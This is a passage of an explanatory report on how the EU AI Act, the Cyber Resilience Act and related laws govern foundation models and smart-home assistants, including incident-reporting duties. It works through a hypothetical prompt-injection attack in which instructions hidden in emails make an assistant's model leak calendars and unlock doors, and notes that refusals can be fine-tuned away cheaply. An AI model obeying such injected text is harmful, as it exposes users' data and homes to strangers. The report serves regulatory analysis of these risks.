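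The Commission bases that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, some of which count users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion. Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't trigger the extra duties by itself, because the Commission still has to decide. The Commission can also consider what a model can do, and it says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

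Suppose one model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and has 50 business customers in the EU, while another took 2 × 10²⁴ and has 50,000. The AI Act presumes that the first has high-impact capabilities. The second stays outside the systemic-risk category unless the Commission designates it, even though a flaw in it could reach 1,000 times as many companies. An advantage of the compute threshold is that a developer can check it before release, when the model has no users.

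The user count is also hard to apply to a cloud catalogue. If 5% of Bedrock's roughly 225,000 customers were EU businesses, that would be about 11,250. The annex counts users to whom a model "has been made available", so every model Bedrock offers in Europe might meet the threshold, even if hardly anyone runs it. If only customers who use a model count, far fewer models would meet it.

On either reading, the count leaves out some of a model's users. A firm that sells booking assistants to 1,000 dental practices may count as one business user, and people who download an open model such as Ergo may not be counted at all.

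### What the developer has to do

The EU AI Act requires developers of foundation models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Open models without systemic risk are exempt. The minimum information required includes accepted inputs, licences and training data. Details of red teaming go into a separate file that regulators can request, so a company building dental software on a model, for example, has no clear right to learn how often prompt injections worked in those tests.

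If a model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires its developer to:

- test the model, including by red teaming, and document the tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attacks

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Amazon released Nova Premier in April 2025, so if it was on sale in Europe before that August, Amazon may finish phasing it out before the duties apply.

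The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, left the reach test and these duties unchanged. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rules for uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties. Amazon, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories. Signatories agree to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Amazon's own voluntary framework has no threshold for manipulation. Signatories also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before releasing it. When companies that build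 on their models request information, they agree to answer, normally within 14 days.

The code gives signatories two days to file a first report on a serious incident if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. None of the four systemic risks the code names clearly covers a home assistant that obeys a stranger's email. Signatories must look for other systemic risks too, but they have a lot of discretion in deciding what counts.

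### When a customer becomes responsible for the model

A company that fine-tunes a model could in principle take on the developer's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PYMNTS quotes, limit this to modifications that significantly change a model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

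Customers often don't know how much computation was used to train the original model. They can instead use a third of the Act's thresholds, which are 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The limit for a model with systemic risk is more than 5,000 times higher. A customer who exceeded the limit would be responsible only for the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

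This spares small companies from writing safety reports on models they barely changed. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because a customer can remove a model's refusals with very little computation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, calls the one-third test an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could still argue that a customer who removed a model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk. The FAQ is less flexible and says that customers become responsible when they exceed the one-third threshold.

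A company can also be responsible for a system it builds on another company's model, even if it doesn't change the model. If the system is high-risk, the Omnibus requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier promises the information and technical access the company needs. If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the system's original supplier must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated beforehand that nobody may use the system that way. A dentist's booking assistant probably isn't high-risk, so its supplier would get only the basic information about the model.

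### Smart speakers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Its list of "important" products, which springlex (2024) reproduces, includes "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", smart locks and security cameras. According to the European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, members of the Parliament had home assistants added during negotiations.

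A product's core function determines whether it counts as an "important product" under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. An Echo speaker would probably qualify, but a phone doesn't qualify just because it contains an assistant. Manufacturers of home assistants can certify their own products if they follow an approved European standard. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. The product standards are due by December 31, 2026.

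Most of the law applies from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess risks, including those from other companies' components, and sell products with secure default settings. They must also test products regularly and fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

Products must also have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. This is difficult for products that run on a language model, since no model resists every prompt injection. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, treats this as a question of risk. A manufacturer could probably keep a model that sometimes follows injected instructions if the door lock also requires a PIN. The draft also says that a flaw can be "known" without a CVE number, for example if a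 researcher has reported it to the manufacturer.

AgentCore's default role had no CVE number either, but the CRA may not cover AgentCore. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises the final guidance of July 27, says software that people access only remotely is usually out of scope.

Reporting duties started earlier, on September 11, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of a flaw attackers are actively exploiting, or of a severe incident affecting a product's security, has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller account. The final report is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available for a flaw, and within a month for an incident. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the duties also cover older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports.

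The duty to report a flaw applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Yair's demonstrations against Gemini would not have met this condition, however serious the flaw was.

### A flaw in someone else's home assistant

Suppose a German company sells a home assistant that runs on an American developer's model, which the developer hosts in its own cloud. Attackers send the assistant's users emails containing hidden instructions. The model follows them, sending users' calendars to the attackers and unlocking some front doors.

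The first complaint arrives on Monday, March 1, 2027. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the company becomes reasonably certain from its logs that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Under the draft guidance, the reporting deadlines run from that point, not from the complaint, if the company investigated promptly. Its early warning is due by 10 a.m. on Thursday and its full notification by 10 a.m. on Saturday. If it adds a PIN check on March 15, the final report is due by March 29. The company must also inform affected users.

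Other laws may require further reports. GDPR is the EU's privacy law, and NIS2 covers the security of important services, including cloud computing.

| Who reports | What, and under which law | To whom | Deadline | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's manufacturer | Exploited flaw (CRA) | Germany's incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a remedy | Is the flaw in its product? |
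| Assistant's manufacturer | Leak of personal data (GDPR) | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Little, since calendars leaked |
| Assistant's manufacturer | Flaw in a component (CRA) | Model's developer | None fixed; the duty starts in December 2027 | Does a hosted model count? |
| Model's developer | Serious incident (AI Act) | AI Office | Without undue delay | Does the model have systemic risk, and was the harm serious enough? |
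| Model's developer, as cloud provider | Significant incident (NIS2) | National response team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Did the cloud service itself have an incident? |

The first doubt arises because the CRA covers flaws "contained in" a manufacturer's product. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) that manufacturers couldn't tell how far the law covered cloud services. Under the Commission's draft, remote software is part of a product if the product needs it to perform a function and the manufacturer designed it or had it custom-made. The draft treats software that the manufacturer merely licenses more like another company's component. In one of its examples, a bank adds another company's support chat to its app. The chat isn't part of the bank's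 product, but the bank must assess the chat's risks and isolate it from accounts and payments.

The German company could therefore say that the flaw is in the developer's model. A regulator could reply that the product also had its own flaw, because it let text from an email open a door without a PIN. The regulator seems to have the better argument, and reporting would be safer for the company. But the same test gives an odd result for Alexa+, where Nova would probably count as part of Amazon's product, because Amazon designed it, while Claude would count as a component.

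The developer's duty is less certain. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A burglary might qualify, but an attack that opened a door and harmed nobody probably wouldn't. The developer may not even know about the attack, because the manufacturer's duty to report flaws in components hasn't started. The draft says manufacturers should take care in choosing hosted services, but doesn't clearly extend the duty to report component flaws to those services. The European Commission also leaves the question of how the CRA and the AI Act relate to possible later guidance.

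If the assistant counted as high-risk, its manufacturer would eventually also have to report serious incidents under the AI Act. Most home assistants probably won't be high-risk, because the Omnibus excludes AI used only for convenience from its definition of a safety component, unless a failure would endanger health or safety.

The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose developer made the underlying model. National authorities would supervise the German assistant, because its model comes from another company. It is less clear who would supervise Alexa+, because it uses both Amazon's and Anthropic's models. Alexa+ speakers might also fall under an exception for products covered by other EU safety laws, including one on radio equipment.

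Suppose 50 other companies sell assistants that run on the same model. Neither law clearly requires the German company to warn them, and each company must report a flaw only after attackers exploit it in its own product. The response teams may notice the common cause if several companies name the same model in their reports. Until then, the other companies depend on the developer or on voluntary flaw reporting for a warning.

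### One event, several reports

Industry groups object that companies must report the same attack to several authorities while still trying to stop it. *Digital Omnibus package*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, says the overlapping laws require similar but not identical information on different timetables. The German company in the example would have to file at least four reports with two sets of authorities. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) calls for a single entry point for reports under all the main cybersecurity laws and the AI Act.

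The Commission proposed a single entry point in November 2025, in a separate part of the Omnibus package. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes it as a way to streamline cybersecurity reporting, but *Regulatory Simplification*, from the telecoms company Telefónica, notes that the proposal doesn't yet include AI incidents. BILL's automated tracker, also titled *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, lists the proposal as still under negotiation on October 7, 2026.

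Regulators have made some smaller changes in the meantime. The CRA guidance defines "becoming aware" in line with GDPR and NIS2, so a company can use one test to decide when its deadlines start. Under the Omnibus, high-risk AI systems that meet the relevant CRA requirements also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. A single portal would save more work, but the German company would still have to decide whether a flaw in a rented model counts as a flaw in its own product.

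US law depends less on how widely a model is used. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, regardless of how many businesses use their models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law limits critical safety incidents to events such as a catastrophic harm or a dangerous loss of control over a model, so most hijackings of home assistants wouldn't qualify. The federal government designed the Cyber Trust Mark, its security label for smart devices, as a voluntary scheme. American companies that sell assistants in Europe must still follow the EU's rules.
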